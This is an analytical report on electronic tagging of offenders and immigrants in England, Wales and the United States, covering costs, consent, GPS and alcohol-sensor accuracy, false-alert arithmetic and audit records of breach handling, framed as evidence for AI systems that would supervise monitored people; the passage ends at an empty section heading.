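# Electronic monitoring of offenders: the evidence, and what it implies for AI that monitors people who cannot refuse

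## What electronic monitoring is and why the people under it cannot easily refuse

Electronic monitoring uses a worn device or a phone to check remotely where a person is, or whether they have been drinking, on the orders of a court, prison or other authority. The worn device is usually strapped to the ankle and called a tag or ankle monitor. Courts order tags for people awaiting trial or serving sentences in the community, prisons release people on condition that they wear one, and immigration authorities use them on foreign nationals whose cases are still open. In most of these settings the authority could have locked the person up instead, and a tag costs far less than detention. The prison and probation service for England and Wales puts the direct cost of tagging at about £4,900 per person per year, according to *Electronic monitoring* (2026), a review by the National Audit Office, the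 UK's public spending watchdog. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) estimates that its monitoring programme costs $8 a day, against $150 for detention. Hankinson (2025) quoted these figures in congressional testimony arguing for more detention.

### Origins

The first experiments with electronic monitoring took place in the mid-1960s, when Ralph Schwitzgebel, a psychologist at Harvard, and his twin brother Robert turned surplus military radio gear into portable transmitters and gave them to young volunteers in the Boston area, some of whom had criminal records. The brothers hoped to use the equipment to reward people for turning up to work and appointments, but no court or prison adopted it.

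Courts began using electronic monitoring in 1983, when Jack Love, a judge in Albuquerque, New Mexico, ordered a man on probation to wear an ankle transmitter that showed whether he was at home. Love credited a Spider-Man comic with the idea. Companies soon began supplying monitors, including BI Incorporated, a Colorado firm that began by tracking cattle in the 1970s and is now the world's largest maker of monitors, according to Truthout's *E-Carceration Is the Newest Surveillance Trend Spreading Across the Globe*.

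England and Wales ran small trials of tagging from 1989 and adopted it nationally in 1999, at first only to enforce curfews. Satellite tags followed in November 2018 and alcohol tags in 2020 and 2021, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Technical note* (2026). Tagging has grown quickly since then. The ministry expects the Sentencing Act 2026, which moves more offenders out of prison, to add up to 22,000 tagged people a year from 2027.

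### What the devices measure

A radio-frequency tag checks whether the wearer is at home. It sends a short-range signal to a base unit in the house, which detects when the signal stops. The equipment cannot track where the wearer goes once they are out of range. Authorities use these tags where a curfew is the only condition.

A GPS tag records location around the clock. Officials can use it to check whether the wearer has entered a forbidden area or attended an appointment, or to keep a record of everywhere the wearer goes, which is called "trail monitoring". An alcohol tag measures alcohol in sweat. In England and Wales, a court can ban an offender from drinking for up to 120 days if the crime was alcohol-related, and use the tag to enforce the ban.

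Some monitoring uses a phone or similar device instead of an ankle tag. In Britain, the Home Office uses a device that periodically asks the holder for a biometric check, but only in immigration cases. ICE has a smartphone app called SmartLINK, a GPS wristwatch, and an older system of scheduled phone calls in which software matches the caller's voice to a stored voiceprint. A biometric check establishes who responded and when, but gives no information about the time between checks unless the phone also tracks location.

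Each of these devices measures a stand-in for what the authority cares about, which is usually crime. Depending on the device, the stand-in is a strap's proximity to a box, a strap's coordinates, or ethanol on the skin. Laboratory and field tests have found that the accuracy of these measurements varies.

### From a reading to a sanction

For example, a man in England might be on court bail with a curfew from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. and a radio-frequency tag. At 9 p.m. on a Monday, the base unit loses the tag's signal. The system generates an alert, which is an unchecked message that a reading looks like non-compliance. He may have gone out, he may be in the bath, or the base unit may have failed.

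The alert goes to a monitoring centre that the outsourcing company Serco runs day and night, where staff must review every alert. If they conclude that he broke his curfew, Serco notifies the police and then sends a "breach pack", a file of evidence that an official can act on. The alert becomes a breach once someone has checked the non-compliance and reported it to the body with power over him.

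Under its contract, Serco counts violations over a day that runs from 7 a.m. to 6:59 the next morning. It then has until 10 a.m. to send the first notice and until noon the following day to send the pack. The pack for the Monday curfew is therefore due by noon on Wednesday, 39 hours after the signal dropped. The time limit for the pack ranges from 29 to 53 hours depending on when the breach happens, though cases involving a small group of very high-risk people are handled faster. Some of the officials and other stakeholders interviewed by the National Audit Office had assumed that a breach would bring an immediate response.

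The police then assess the risk, decide what to do and tell Serco. No one has set a target for how fast they should act. If they bring the man back to court, the judge can leave his bail conditions unchanged, tighten them, or send him to jail to await trial.

Much of this chain consists of people interpreting sensor data, and this is where an AI supervisor would come in. Here, an AI supervisor means an AI system that interprets data about a monitored person and recommends or triggers a response, whether or not a human signs it off. Most of the evidence from tagging concerns a much cruder system, in which a sensor reading crosses a threshold and a clerk deals with the alert. Applying that evidence to AI requires inference, which is sounder for some links of the chain than for others. For instance, interpreting alerts better would not fix a dead battery, but it could make a big difference to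 who gets a breach report.

### Who is under monitoring

The official caseload for England and Wales was 27,496 on 30 September 2026, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Electronic monitoring caseload*. The table combines counts from that publication with the National Audit Office's account of who handles each group.

| Group | People | Who orders the tag | Who responds to a breach | Most serious listed outcome |
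|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving prison | 10,290 | Prison or Parole Board | Probation | Recall to prison |
| Court bail | 9,060 | Courts | Police | Custody until trial |
| Immigration bail | 4,041 | Home Office | Home Office | Detention for removal, or prosecution |
| Court sentence | 4,003 | Courts | Probation | Return to court |
| "Specials" (very high risk) | 102 | Prison and Home Office | Probation, police and Home Office | As for prison leavers or immigration |

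Nearly half of these people are on some form of bail. Those on court bail are awaiting a hearing or trial, and many will not have been convicted of what they are charged with.

The Ministry of Justice's *Electronic Monitoring Statistics Publication, England and Wales* (2026) reported 28,687 people being monitored on 31 March, the source of the widely quoted 28,700. The ministry's figure for 30 June was lower, at 27,847, although use of tags had not fallen. Solicitor News' *Electronic tagging numbers drop after data clean-up reveals expired monitoring orders* (2026) explains that officials had closed expired orders still live on the supplier's database and removed expired cases whose equipment had sent no signal for more than 14 days. The Criminal Justice Joint Inspectorates' *Electronic monitoring in practice*, an inspection published in October, described the June figure as growth of over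 2,300 in a year.

Being on the list also does not guarantee that a person is monitored. In March the prison and probation service was reviewing about 8,900 cases in which records showed an active order but no tag. The ministry later said that roughly 5,450 people who should have been monitored were not, according to Civil Service World's *Watchdog sounds alarm on MoJ's tagging ambitions*.

The United States has no national count of people under electronic monitoring. The Vera Institute of Justice, a criminal justice reform group, gathered data from agencies in all 50 states and more than 500 counties. From these data, its *People on Electronic Monitoring* estimates that 254,700 adults were monitored in 2021. Criminal courts and corrections agencies accounted for 150,700 and ICE for 103,900. A year later, ICE alone was monitoring 360,000.

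The newest figures cover only immigration. Prison Policy Initiative's *The federal system* lists 183,181 people in ICE's Alternatives to Detention programme. That slightly overstates the number under electronic monitoring, since about 7 percent of participants had no device when Hankinson testified in March 2025. The total has halved since 2022, but the mix has become harsher, with more people on ankle monitors. *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors* (Kocher 2026) cites ICE data showing 53,192 people on them on 11 July 2026, up from 20,012 at the first count of the current administration.

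### What agreement is worth when the alternative is a cell

A prisoner in England can leave early under a scheme called home detention curfew if he accepts a tag. If he signs, he consents to monitoring in one sense, but his signature is evidence of willingness only to the extent that unwilling prisoners would have refused to sign.

A person is willing, in the sense used here, if they would accept the tag even when free to decline without penalty. A signature's strength as evidence of willingness is the probability that a willing person signs divided by the probability that an unwilling person signs. If 98 percent of willing people and 95 percent of unwilling people sign, the ratio is 1.03. These numbers are invented but plausible when the alternative is prison. Anyone who thought the odds of willingness were even before seeing the signature should still think they are about even afterwards.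 The signature does show that the person prefers the tag to prison.

A serious reply is that an extra option does not harm someone who can turn it down, and that a man who gets home to his children six weeks early has gained from the offer, whether or not we call his signature consent. That seems right if he would otherwise have been in prison, but it applies to the bargain as a whole, not to each of its terms. Someone who accepts a curfew tag to get out of prison has not expressed a view on how long a company should keep the data or how many false alerts are tolerable.

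The reply doesn't apply to many wearers, because they would not otherwise have been in a cell. Medill on the Hill reported that an asylum seeker, a single mother, had attended routine check-ins for five years without a problem when officials ordered her to wear an ankle monitor. Her lawyer said she then lost at least one job. Kocher writes that in July 2026 hundreds of Haitians living lawfully in Ohio received letters telling them to report to an office in Cincinnati, and that many of them left wearing a tag. In such cases monitoring replaces lighter supervision and increases the total amount of control, which criminologists call net-widening.

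Authorities often impose monitoring without asking for the wearer's consent. In the 19 English and Welsh police areas that run the scheme, trail monitoring is a compulsory condition of release for eligible adults who have served time for theft, burglary or robbery. The Immigration Act 2016 obliges the Home Secretary to impose monitoring on foreign nationals who are on immigration bail and facing deportation. A court, however, can order an offender to undergo treatment for alcohol dependency only if the offender agrees.

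Some people do refuse. In February 2026 Serco fitted a tag on only 62 percent of the adults it visited, after two attempts. The National Audit Office lists refusal among the reasons, along with people being out. But refusing a condition of bail or release is a failure to comply, and it exposes the person to the outcomes in the right-hand column of the table. Courts and data-protection regulators have had to decide how much weight to give agreement when refusal has these consequences.

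### How monitoring might change behaviour

Electronic monitoring is usually thought to reduce crime through deterrence. Criminologists generally hold that the certainty of being caught discourages crime more than the severity of the punishment, and a burglar wearing a GPS tag knows that police can compare its location record with the addresses of recent burglaries. A radio-frequency tag provides much less certainty. It makes detection near-certain only for breaking curfew, and even then the consequence may be days away.

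Curfews could also reduce crime without changing anyone's mind, because a person who is at home at 2 a.m. can't be out breaking into cars. This effect should end when the tag comes off, and it gives little protection to anyone who shares the house.

A tag might also let people keep what they would lose in prison, such as a job, a tenancy or daily contact with their children. If these things keep people out of trouble, the benefit could outlast the tag. But this benefit exists only when the alternative is prison. People who would otherwise be free don't need a tag to keep their jobs, and they may well lose them because of it. The Amica Center, which provides legal services to immigrants facing removal, lists social stigma and difficulty keeping work among the harms it sees in clients on monitors.

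Tags also work against the wearer by making small infractions visible. If someone on a curfew gets home twenty minutes late, a tag produces an alert, but without one they would probably never hear about it. Recorded rule-breaking can therefore rise while behaviour stays the same or improves, and if breaches lead to custody, monitoring can increase the prison population it was meant to reduce.

These accounts predict different effects. Deterrence and curfews should reduce reoffending while the tag is on. The benefit of preserved ties should appear later, and only in comparison with prison. Heightened detection should raise recorded rule violations without raising crime. The National Audit Office reports that government evaluations found less reoffending among people wearing radio-frequency tags, though there are gaps in the evidence about what happens once the tag comes off. An expert roundtable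 summarised in the Government Office for Science's *Emerging technologies for offender rehabilitation* (2026) judged the evidence mixed and thought the setting in which officials use a technology matters more than what it can do.

### Terms for reading the evidence

A technical violation is breaking a condition of supervision, such as a curfew, without committing a new crime. Reoffending is committing a new crime after release or sentence. Studies measure it by arrest, conviction or return to prison, and the choice matters. In England and Wales, 12,338 people were recalled to prison between April and June 2026, according to the Howard League's *More people were recalled to prison than released* (2026). That total covers recalls for any reason, so a study that counted every return to prison as reoffending would treat a missed curfew the same as a robbery.

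We can't say whether tagging works without specifying the comparison condition, which is what the monitored people would otherwise have had. That could be prison, ordinary supervision or unsupervised freedom.

A false positive is a positive result where there was nothing to find. In monitoring this is a false alert, one that the system raises although the wearer broke no condition. A false negative is a real violation that the system misses. The measure that matters most to a person facing a sanction is positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct:

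PPV = true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives)

With *p* for the share of cases in which there really is a violation, *s* for the share of violations that the system catches, and *f* for the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags, this becomes

PPV = *sp* ÷ (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When violations are rare, *f*(1 − *p*) can be much larger than *sp* even for a good sensor. Official data reported by Solicitor News show that in June 2026 alcohol tags registered no alcohol or tamper alert on 98.3 percent of the days they were worn, which leaves about 170 days with an alert in every 10,000. If the tags wrongly flagged 1 percent of days without a violation, about 99 of those 170 days would be falsely flagged and PPV would be about 42 percent. If they wrongly flagged 0.1 percent, only about 10 would be falsely flagged and PPV would be about 94 percent. Both error rates sound low,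 and the published figure fits both equally well. The 98.3 percent is also not a sobriety rate, because it includes any day on which a wearer drank and the tag missed it.

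## Laboratory and field tests of tags and alcohol sensors

Choosing between those two error rates requires a test in which the wearer's actual location or alcohol consumption is already known. Such tests are surprisingly scarce for equipment whose readings can lead to prison. Many published trials instead count alerts, which shows how often a device goes off but not how often it is wrong.

### How a GPS tag finds its position

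GPS satellites continuously broadcast their positions and the time. A receiver compares the time a signal left the satellite with the time it arrived and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get a distance. With a perfect clock, three such distances would normally fix a position. A tag has a cheap clock, so it needs a fourth satellite to work out the clock's error as well. The distance it measures to satellite *i* is

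ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + cb + eᵢ

where *x* is the wearer's position, *sᵢ* the satellite's, *c* the speed of light, *b* the error in the receiver's clock, and *eᵢ* everything else that goes wrong. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so very small timing errors matter.

*Why GPS makes distances bigger than they are* (2015) lists several sources of error, including imprecise data about the satellites' orbits, faults in the receiver, and poor satellite geometry. When the visible satellites are close together in the sky, a small error in distance causes a large error in position. The satellites also keep moving, so the error changes even while the wearer sits still. The recorded position can move away from the real one and return a few minutes later, which supervisors call drift.

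Buildings make satellite positioning less accurate. Roofs and walls weaken signals that are already faint, and in a narrow street a signal may bounce off a façade before it reaches the tag, which makes the satellite seem further away than it is. In *SaferCross* (2018), a test of a pedestrian safety app, a participant carried a smartphone along known routes, and the researchers measured how far each recorded point lay from the route. The average error was 0.9 metres in a rural area and 12.9 metres in a city. The test used a phone rather than a tag, but the same physics applies to both. A curfew zone drawn tightly around a city flat should therefore produce more false alerts than one around a farmhouse, even if both wearers stay in all night.

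The tag must then send its position over the mobile phone network, which can fail separately. This is usually less serious than losing the satellite signal, because the tag can store its location points and send them when coverage returns. Without a satellite signal, the tag has no new location points to store.

### Field tests in California and Indiana

In 2007 California's prison department tried out two designs on high-risk sex offenders on parole. A one-piece tag holds everything in a box on the ankle. A two-piece system has a small ankle cuff linked by radio to a tracker that the wearer carries. The department planned to test 80 two-piece units from four suppliers, but dropped two suppliers within two weeks, one over the safety of its equipment and the other for not meeting the terms of its contract. *Report on the Results of the CDCR Two-Piece GPS System Field Test* (Jannetta, Myers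 and colleagues, 2007) compares the remaining 40 two-piece units with 40 one-piece tags over about two months. The rates in the table are for a caseload of 20 wearers.

| Measure | Two-piece | One-piece |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts of all kinds per day | 8.49 | 6.78 |
| Alerts per day for leaving a required area | 3.48 | 5.76 |
| Median length of those alerts | 43 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Spells without a GPS position per day | 16.99 | 1.87 |
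| Total time without a GPS position per day | 1,163 minutes | 1,152 minutes |
| Wearers whose unit needed replacing within 60 days | 35% | 0% |

The one-piece tags produced roughly one alert per wearer every three days. The two-piece systems produced somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The county seems to have mattered at least as much as the design, since the same one-piece model generated 9.68 alerts a day in one county and 4.24 in the other.

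Alerts for leaving a required area, such as the home during a curfew, were the most common kind on the one-piece tags. In both caseloads that used these tags, the median such alert cleared within three minutes. Jannetta and colleagues interpret a run of short alerts as a sign of drift in the recorded location. That seems right, although some of the alerts may have been caused by people briefly going outside, for example to take out the rubbish.

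The one-piece and two-piece systems both lost the satellite signal for about 58 minutes per wearer per day, or 4 percent of the time. The two-piece systems had many short gaps, while the one-piece tags had few gaps, averaging more than ten hours each. This average was so high partly because a technical fault at the supplier left two units without a position for about a week each.

The parole agents also logged how long they spent investigating alerts and what they thought had caused the alerts. Agents using one-piece tags attributed 65 percent of this time to equipment problems, compared with 26 percent for agents using two-piece systems. The one-piece figure comes almost entirely from one agent, who attributed 16.8 of the 20.7 minutes he spent on alerts each day to the equipment, while his counterpart in the other county attributed none. The signal may have been worse in one county, or the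 two agents may have differed in how readily they suspected the wearer. Nobody checked their judgments independently.

The alert rate depended partly on settings. The two-piece systems raised an alert when the cuff and the tracker were too far apart. One supplier allowed a five-minute grace period, and its caseload had 1.74 of these alerts a day. The other allowed none and had 5.91, although some of those occurred because cuffs and trackers that had been working properly lost their radio link. One man was sent back to prison after ten such alerts in 30 days.

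The California trial did not compare recorded positions with true ones. Its finding that the two designs were equally accurate is based on the impressions of parole staff.

Rates of signal loss are hard to compare between systems. *An Assessment of the Indiana Department of Correction GPS Pilot Program* (Center for Criminal Justice Research, 2008) analysed records from 87 sex offenders on parole who wore a two-piece system. The system lost its GPS signal 11 times per wearer per day in one district and 16 times in the other, while California's two-piece systems lost it less than once. Indiana's buildings are unlikely to explain so large a gap. It is more likely that the two states' systems counted lost signals differently.

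Staff in Indiana sometimes saw a wearer appear to travel an enormous distance and return within a few minutes, and they ignored it. Wearers who worked in steel-framed buildings disappeared from the map in the morning and reappeared when they left later in the day. This didn't trouble the staff because they knew where these people worked. Without that knowledge, they could not have told from the signal whether a wearer was at work or missing.

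The records could also clear people. A police officer from another county suspected one wearer of stalking, but the wearer's location history showed that he had been elsewhere. The police were looking for someone with the same name. An error of 30 metres makes no difference in a case like that, but it matters a great deal in deciding whether a man was inside his home at 7:05 p.m.

### Radio-frequency tags

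A radio-frequency tag avoids most of these problems because it doesn't calculate a position. The Indiana system used a short-range radio link to confirm that the wearer was near the tracker, which gives an indirect measure of how reliable such a link can be. The link dropped 0.28 times per wearer per day in one district and 0.07 times in the other, far less often than the GPS signal. Some of those drops presumably happened because the wearer walked away from the tracker.

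This steadiness comes with a loss of precision. One of the systems in the California trial switched to a radio check while its tracker was charging. In that mode it could not register drift, only whether the equipment was within 250 feet (76 metres) of the base, which is far enough to include the neighbours' gardens on both sides. A larger radius produces fewer false alerts but misses more real absences.

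### California's 2011 tests

When California decided to move its whole GPS programme to one supplier, it tested the tags of its two existing contractors, a division of 3M and the Houston company Satellite Tracking of People. *Tests found major flaws in parolee GPS monitoring devices* (kolimtiga, 2013), a repost of a Los Angeles Times investigation, describes the tests using interviews and censored documents. For a week in late 2011, parole agents dropped the tags four feet onto concrete, left them in a swimming pool for up to three hours, let the batteries run flat and carried them out of satellite and phone coverage. Batteries died early, cases cracked, and some reported locations were up to three miles off.

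The state said 3M's tags had failed 46 of 102 field-tested standards. The company replied that a quarter of the failures happened because the state had not supplied the phone numbers needed for text alerts. Even if that is right, the tags still failed about 34 standards, a third of those tested. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Alarming ankle monitor findings*, 3M also said its tags missed location points only when the testers were inside a home, hotel, aeroplane or other building. That is an odd defence, because people who wear the tags often have to be at home all night.

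There are reasons to be careful with these results. The three-mile error is the worst case and is little guide to the typical error. The tests also determined who would win a $51 million contract, for which 3M had made the lowest bid. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge rules state GPS contract expansion violated bidding laws* (2013) reports that the judge accepted that the defects justified rejecting 3M's bid, but found that the state had not shown that the tags already in use created a public emergency.

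Prison Legal News' *GPS Monitoring System in Los Angeles Plagued by False Alerts, Ignored Alarms* reports that a 2011 field test of tags used on California's sex offenders found no signal 55 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent in 2007. If the 55 percent figure comes from the same trial, part of the difference is because the testers deliberately looked for places without coverage.

California replaced the 3M tags worn by about 4,000 people. It said the new tags had largely solved the problems but refused to release the test data. Its lawyers had already persuaded a judge to seal information about the failures, arguing that releasing it could help people avoid tracking and give parole violators grounds for appeal. Sealing the information for the second reason means keeping evidence of how often the equipment was wrong from the wearers it was used to accuse.

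### One device in four in Los Angeles County

Los Angeles County's probation department audited its tags in August and September 2013, when 219 people were wearing them. The Los Angeles Times' *One in four GPS devices on criminals in L.A. County were faulty* (2013) describes batteries that would not hold a charge and electronics that produced excessive false alarms. One man had needed 11 replacement tags in a year. Another wore a tag for 45 days that the supplier, Sentinel Offender Services, knew to be faulty. A Sentinel employee told an auditor that a third man's tag had apparently not worked since the day it was fitted.

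Sentinel blamed most of the trouble on untrained probation officers, who mistook flat batteries for broken equipment, and on wearers who did not charge their tags properly. Both explanations have some support. Some officers told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had taught them to use the system (*Probation officials concede failures in GPS tracking of felons*, 2014), and a large proportion of the county's wearers were homeless, with no reliable access to a socket. The head of the probation department told the county's supervisors that the problem was contract oversight, not GPS itself, LAist reported.

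It is difficult to settle the dispute from the records because Sentinel kept so few. Its contract required it to log every false alarm and equipment failure, but investigators found such logs for only three of 139 people before July. In any case, a homeless man whose battery has died looks non-compliant whether the device is bad or badly supported.

### What the American standard requires

In July 2016, after about six years' work, the US Justice Department's research arm published the National Institute of Justice's *Criminal Justice Offender Tracking System Standard* (2016). The director of California's GPS programme sat on the committee that drafted it. Compliance is voluntary, and Brookings' *Decades later, electronic monitoring of offenders is still prone to failure* notes that the United States has no compulsory national standard. To meet the voluntary one, a GPS tag must:

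- find its position within two minutes
- report a location within 10 metres of the true one 90 percent of the time in the open
- report a location within 30 metres of the true one 90 percent of the time inside a structure that imitates the shielding of a house
- store at least ten days of data if it can't transmit
- warn the wearer of a low battery no later than it warns the authority

A tag that records one point a minute records 1,440 a day. Under the indoor requirement, 144 of those could be more than 30 metres from the wearer's true position, with no limit on the size of the error. A compliant tag could therefore place a sleeping person across the street many times a night. Supervisors can draw larger zones or ignore brief exits to deal with this, but the standard leaves those choices to them. Its mandatory requirements specify when and how fast a tag must raise an alert, but do not limit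 false alerts.

Tags have improved since then. CJTEC's *Location Tracking Systems for Community Supervision* (2023), a brief from a testing consortium funded by the National Institute of Justice, describes tags that use several satellite systems at once and switch to phone masts and Wi-Fi when they lose the satellite signal. This should help most indoors, where older tags did worst. But CJTEC still lists false alarms from weak GPS signals as a common problem, and it does not vouch for the manufacturers' claims. All the detailed field results above come from equipment that is at least 13 years old, so they may well overstate the errors of a tag fitted in 2026.

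### How an alcohol tag estimates drinking

About 1 percent of the alcohol a person drinks leaves through the skin. An alcohol tag draws in vapour from just above the skin and passes it over a fuel cell, which oxidises the ethanol and produces a current proportional to the amount. The most widely used model, the SCRAM ankle tag, takes a reading every 30 minutes. The readings form a curve of transdermal (through-the-skin) alcohol concentration.

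A tag's alcohol readings lag behind blood alcohol because ethanol has to diffuse out of the small blood vessels and through the outer layer of skin before it reaches the sensor. The readings usually peak an hour or two after blood alcohol does, sometimes later, and take longer to return to zero. The delay varies between people and between occasions. A tag can therefore give good evidence that somebody drank on Saturday night without reliably showing how drunk they were at 11 p.m.

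The tag also responds to ethanol vapour from hand gel, perfume and cleaning sprays, so analysts don't treat a single high reading as proof of drinking. They look for several consecutive readings above a threshold, typically equivalent to a blood alcohol level of 0.02 percent, and then check whether the curve rose and fell at a rate the human body could produce. Vapour from a spray usually causes a sudden spike that soon fades, whereas a few glasses of wine produce a slow rise and fall lasting hours. The rule should work well for a splash of aftershave, but it is less clearly reliable for a cleaner or house painter who breathes and handles solvents through a whole shift, because repeated exposure can merge the spikes.

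A cautious rule misses some drinking. Marques and McKnight (2009), in *Field and Laboratory Alcohol Detection With 2 Types of Transdermal Devices*, had 22 paid volunteers wear a SCRAM tag while they drank measured doses in a laboratory and whatever they liked outside it. Breath tests supplied the true alcohol levels. The tag detected 57 percent of the 271 drinking episodes in which blood alcohol reached at least 0.02 percent, and 88 percent of those that reached 0.08 percent, the legal limit for driving in most of the United States. False positives were not a problem when the volunteers' blood alcohol was below 0.02 percent.

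So a tag like this would catch most heavy drinking but miss a good deal of light drinking. That may suit a court worried about drunken violence, but it fits less well with an order that bans drinking altogether. Because the tag misses light drinking, a clean record is weaker evidence that someone abstained than a confirmed event is that they drank.

### Remote breath tests

A remote breath tester is a handheld device that the person blows into at set times or when prompted. Some models also record the person's face and location (*Monitoring and Intervention*, 2017). Breath alcohol tracks blood alcohol closely and with almost no lag, which makes the reading much easier to interpret. Mouthwash can cause a false positive, but alcohol in the mouth disperses quickly, so a second test 15 minutes later normally shows whether the first result was false.

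Scheduled tests can miss drinking that happens between them. An average adult clears alcohol at about 0.015 percentage points an hour, so someone who reaches 0.05 percent is back to zero in a little over three hours. With tests at 7 a.m., 3 p.m. and 11 p.m., a person could have a couple of drinks with lunch at noon and pass all three. An ankle tag might detect this drinking because it takes 48 readings a day.

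Unlike an ankle tag, breath testing also produces missed tests, which could mean that the person was drunk, asleep, at work or out of phone coverage. A tag takes readings without the wearer's cooperation, but a breath test needs it several times a day, and each request is another chance to break a condition without drinking.

### Counting errors per person

The following two examples are illustrations with invented error rates.

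Suppose 1,000 people wear alcohol tags and 2 percent of them drink on a given day. The tags detect 90 percent of drinkers and clear 99 percent of the others. Of the 20 drinkers, 18 test positive. Of the 980 who did not drink, an average of 9.8 also test positive. The positive predictive value is 18 ÷ 27.8, or about 65 percent, so roughly one positive in three is false.

Catching more drinkers would hardly help, since only 67 percent of positives would be correct even if the tags caught all 20. Correctly clearing 99.9 percent of sober people instead of 99 percent would cut false positives to about one a day and make 95 percent of positives correct. It therefore makes sense for analysts to require a slow, sustained curve, even though this misses light drinkers.

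The second example concerns what happens after confirmation. Say the analysts' rule is strict enough that a sober wearer has only a 0.1 percent chance of a false confirmed event on any day. Over a drinking ban of the full 120 days, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰ ≈ 0.11

About one in nine people who did not drink at all would have a confirmed violation on file by the end of the monitoring period, even though the manufacturer could truthfully advertise the device as 99.9 percent accurate on sober days.

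The fairness of the system should be judged by a sober wearer's risk of a false event over the whole order, not by the daily rate, because one confirmed event may be enough to bring someone back before a judge, who will not see the 119 days on which the tag worked. To keep that risk below 1 percent over a 120-day order, the false event rate would have to be under about one in 12,000 days.

No small dosing study can show that a device meets that mark. Marques and McKnight's volunteers wore their tags for a total of 96 weeks, or 672 days, and drank on many of those. Even if they had been sober on all 672 days and the tags had recorded no false positives, the true false positive rate could still be as high as 0.45 percent a day, at the 95 percent confidence level. At that rate, a person who stayed sober for 120 days would have a 42 percent chance of at least one false positive. Ruling out the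 error rates that matter would take tens of thousands of days of wear by people independently confirmed to be sober.

The calculation for the 120-day order assumes that errors on different days are independent, but faults in real equipment are not. In the California trial, the one-piece tags that needed replacing tended to fail almost at once or last a long time, and the Los Angeles man who went through 11 tags clearly had more trouble than most wearers. If errors cluster like this, fewer than one in nine sober people would ever face a false accusation, but those who did would face several. That is arguably worse, because a supervisor who sees a fourth violation from the same person will tend to see defiance, when all four readings may come from one bad sensor or from a job that involves solvents. Repeated readings are good evidence only if their errors are independent, and errors from the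 same tag on the same ankle mostly are not.

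## Audits and alert records: how many alerts matter and what happens to them

When tens of thousands of people wear tags, how well the system works depends on the error rate of each device, how many alerts the tags generate, how staff sift them, and what police and probation officers do with the alerts passed on to them. The fullest figures come from England and Wales, where the Ministry of Justice commissioned a review of the alert system. The National Audit Office published the main results in July 2026.

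The review estimated that the system generates between 530,000 and 3 million alerts a year. With about 28,000 people on tags, that is one alert per wearer every three and a half to 19 days. The higher rate is close to that of one-piece GPS tags in California's 2007 field test. Many of the English tags are radio-frequency tags, which should produce fewer alerts.

Serco's staff must review every alert. If each review took five minutes, which is only a guess, the work would fill about 16 full shifts a day at the low estimate and about 91 at the high one. Oddly, the ministry can't say to within a factor of five how many alerts its own system produces.

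### Following 1,000 alerts

Software errors cause 3 to 10 percent of alerts, according to the review. Between 10 and 50 percent of alerts lead to a breach pack. Officials record an outcome for only 20 to 27 percent of those packs, and nearly half of the recorded outcomes are "no further action". The table applies these shares to 1,000 alerts.

| Stage | If 10% of alerts lead to a pack | If 50% do |
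|---|---|---|
| Breach packs sent | 100 | 500 |
| Packs with a recorded outcome | 20–27 | 100–135 |
| Packs where the recorded outcome was some action | about 10–14 | about 50–70 |
| Packs with no recorded outcome | 73–80 | 365–400 |

In these records, officials acted on between 10 and 70 of every 1,000 alerts. That action could be anything from talking to the person about compliance to recalling them to prison.

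The two ends of these ranges may describe the same workload, since 10 percent of 3 million alerts is 300,000 breach packs and 50 percent of 530,000 is 265,000. Perhaps the review counted alerts in two ways, so that a signal dropping five times in an evening was five alerts on one count and one on the other. That is speculation, but if it is right, officials receive about 280,000 packs a year, or about ten per wearer, and most of the uncertainty is about how much sifting Serco does first.

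### What the missing outcomes hide

These figures do not give the positive predictive value of an alert. A police officer might choose "no further action" because the tag had lost its signal, because the wearer got home ten minutes late, or because nobody was free to visit, so that outcome does not mean the alert was false. A warning does not prove that the wearer did anything wrong either, since the officer may have seen only the breach pack. The 3 to 10 percent of alerts caused by software errors is best treated as a minimum for false alerts, because it presumably leaves out those caused by drifting GPS positions and weak phone signals.

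Even the simpler question of how often a breach pack leads to action has no useful answer. Let *r* be the share of packs with a recorded outcome and *n* the share of recorded outcomes that are "no further action". The share of all packs that led to action, *A*, must then lie between two limits:

*r*(1 − *n*) ≤ *A* ≤ 1 − *rn*

The lower limit assumes that officials acted on none of the unrecorded cases, and the upper limit assumes that they acted on all of them. If *r* is 27 percent and *n* is about half, *A* could be anywhere from about 14 to about 86 percent. If *r* is 20 percent, the range is 10 to 90 percent.

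The true figure is probably nearer the bottom of the range, because a recall to prison creates its own paperwork, while an officer who glances at a pack and takes no action has little reason to log the decision. It could be nearer the top if busy officers find it quicker to enter "no further action" on a trivial case than to write up a serious one.

Officials are supposed to record these decisions. Police forces follow a process that ends with telling Serco what they decided, and under national guidance probation administrators should prompt their colleagues if no outcome is recorded within five days. Yet about three-quarters of packs have no recorded outcome.

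Without records of alert outcomes, nobody can tell whether an absence at 2 a.m. predicts anything worse than one at 7:05 p.m. does. Nor can anyone check whether one model of tag reports its wearers for breaches more often than another, or whether some police forces pursue breaches that others ignore. Anyone building software to rank alerts by importance would also need these records to develop and test it.

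A fairly small study could fill much of the gap. If investigators took 1,000 breach packs at random and established what had happened in each case, they could estimate, to within about three percentage points, the share that were correct. This would be hard, because the tag often provides the only evidence. Still, an investigator could check each case more thoroughly than most alerts are checked, by asking the wearer, testing the equipment and looking for a pay slip or a hospital record.

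### Mistakes in the order itself

Some alerts are wrong for reasons unrelated to the sensor. Before Serco can fit a tag, it needs an order stating who the person is, where they live and what they must do. Court staff told the National Audit Office that they type these orders by hand, often during live hearings and under time pressure. Serco receives about 220 new orders a day.

The prison and probation service is introducing a partly automated order form to reduce mistakes, but in May 2026 about 21 percent of orders made with it still contained errors. If that rate applied to all new orders, about 46 a day would be faulty. Typical faults are missing personal details, order information or paperwork. Serco often has to correct mistakes that the courts and the prison service made, because neither is clearly accountable for the quality of an order.

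Most of these mistakes probably delay monitoring rather than produce false accusations. But a wrong curfew time or address could trigger an alert against someone who has broken no condition the judge imposed, even though the tag works properly and the alert matches the order on file. Laboratory tests of the tag would never reveal this error, and a careful reviewer at the monitoring centre would probably miss it too, because the reviewer compares the reading with the same faulty order.

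Orders can also stay open after they expire. It is unknown how many alerts came from the expired orders that officials closed in June 2026, but people who have finished a curfew are free to go out in the evening, which could trigger an alert if their order is still open.

### People with no working tag

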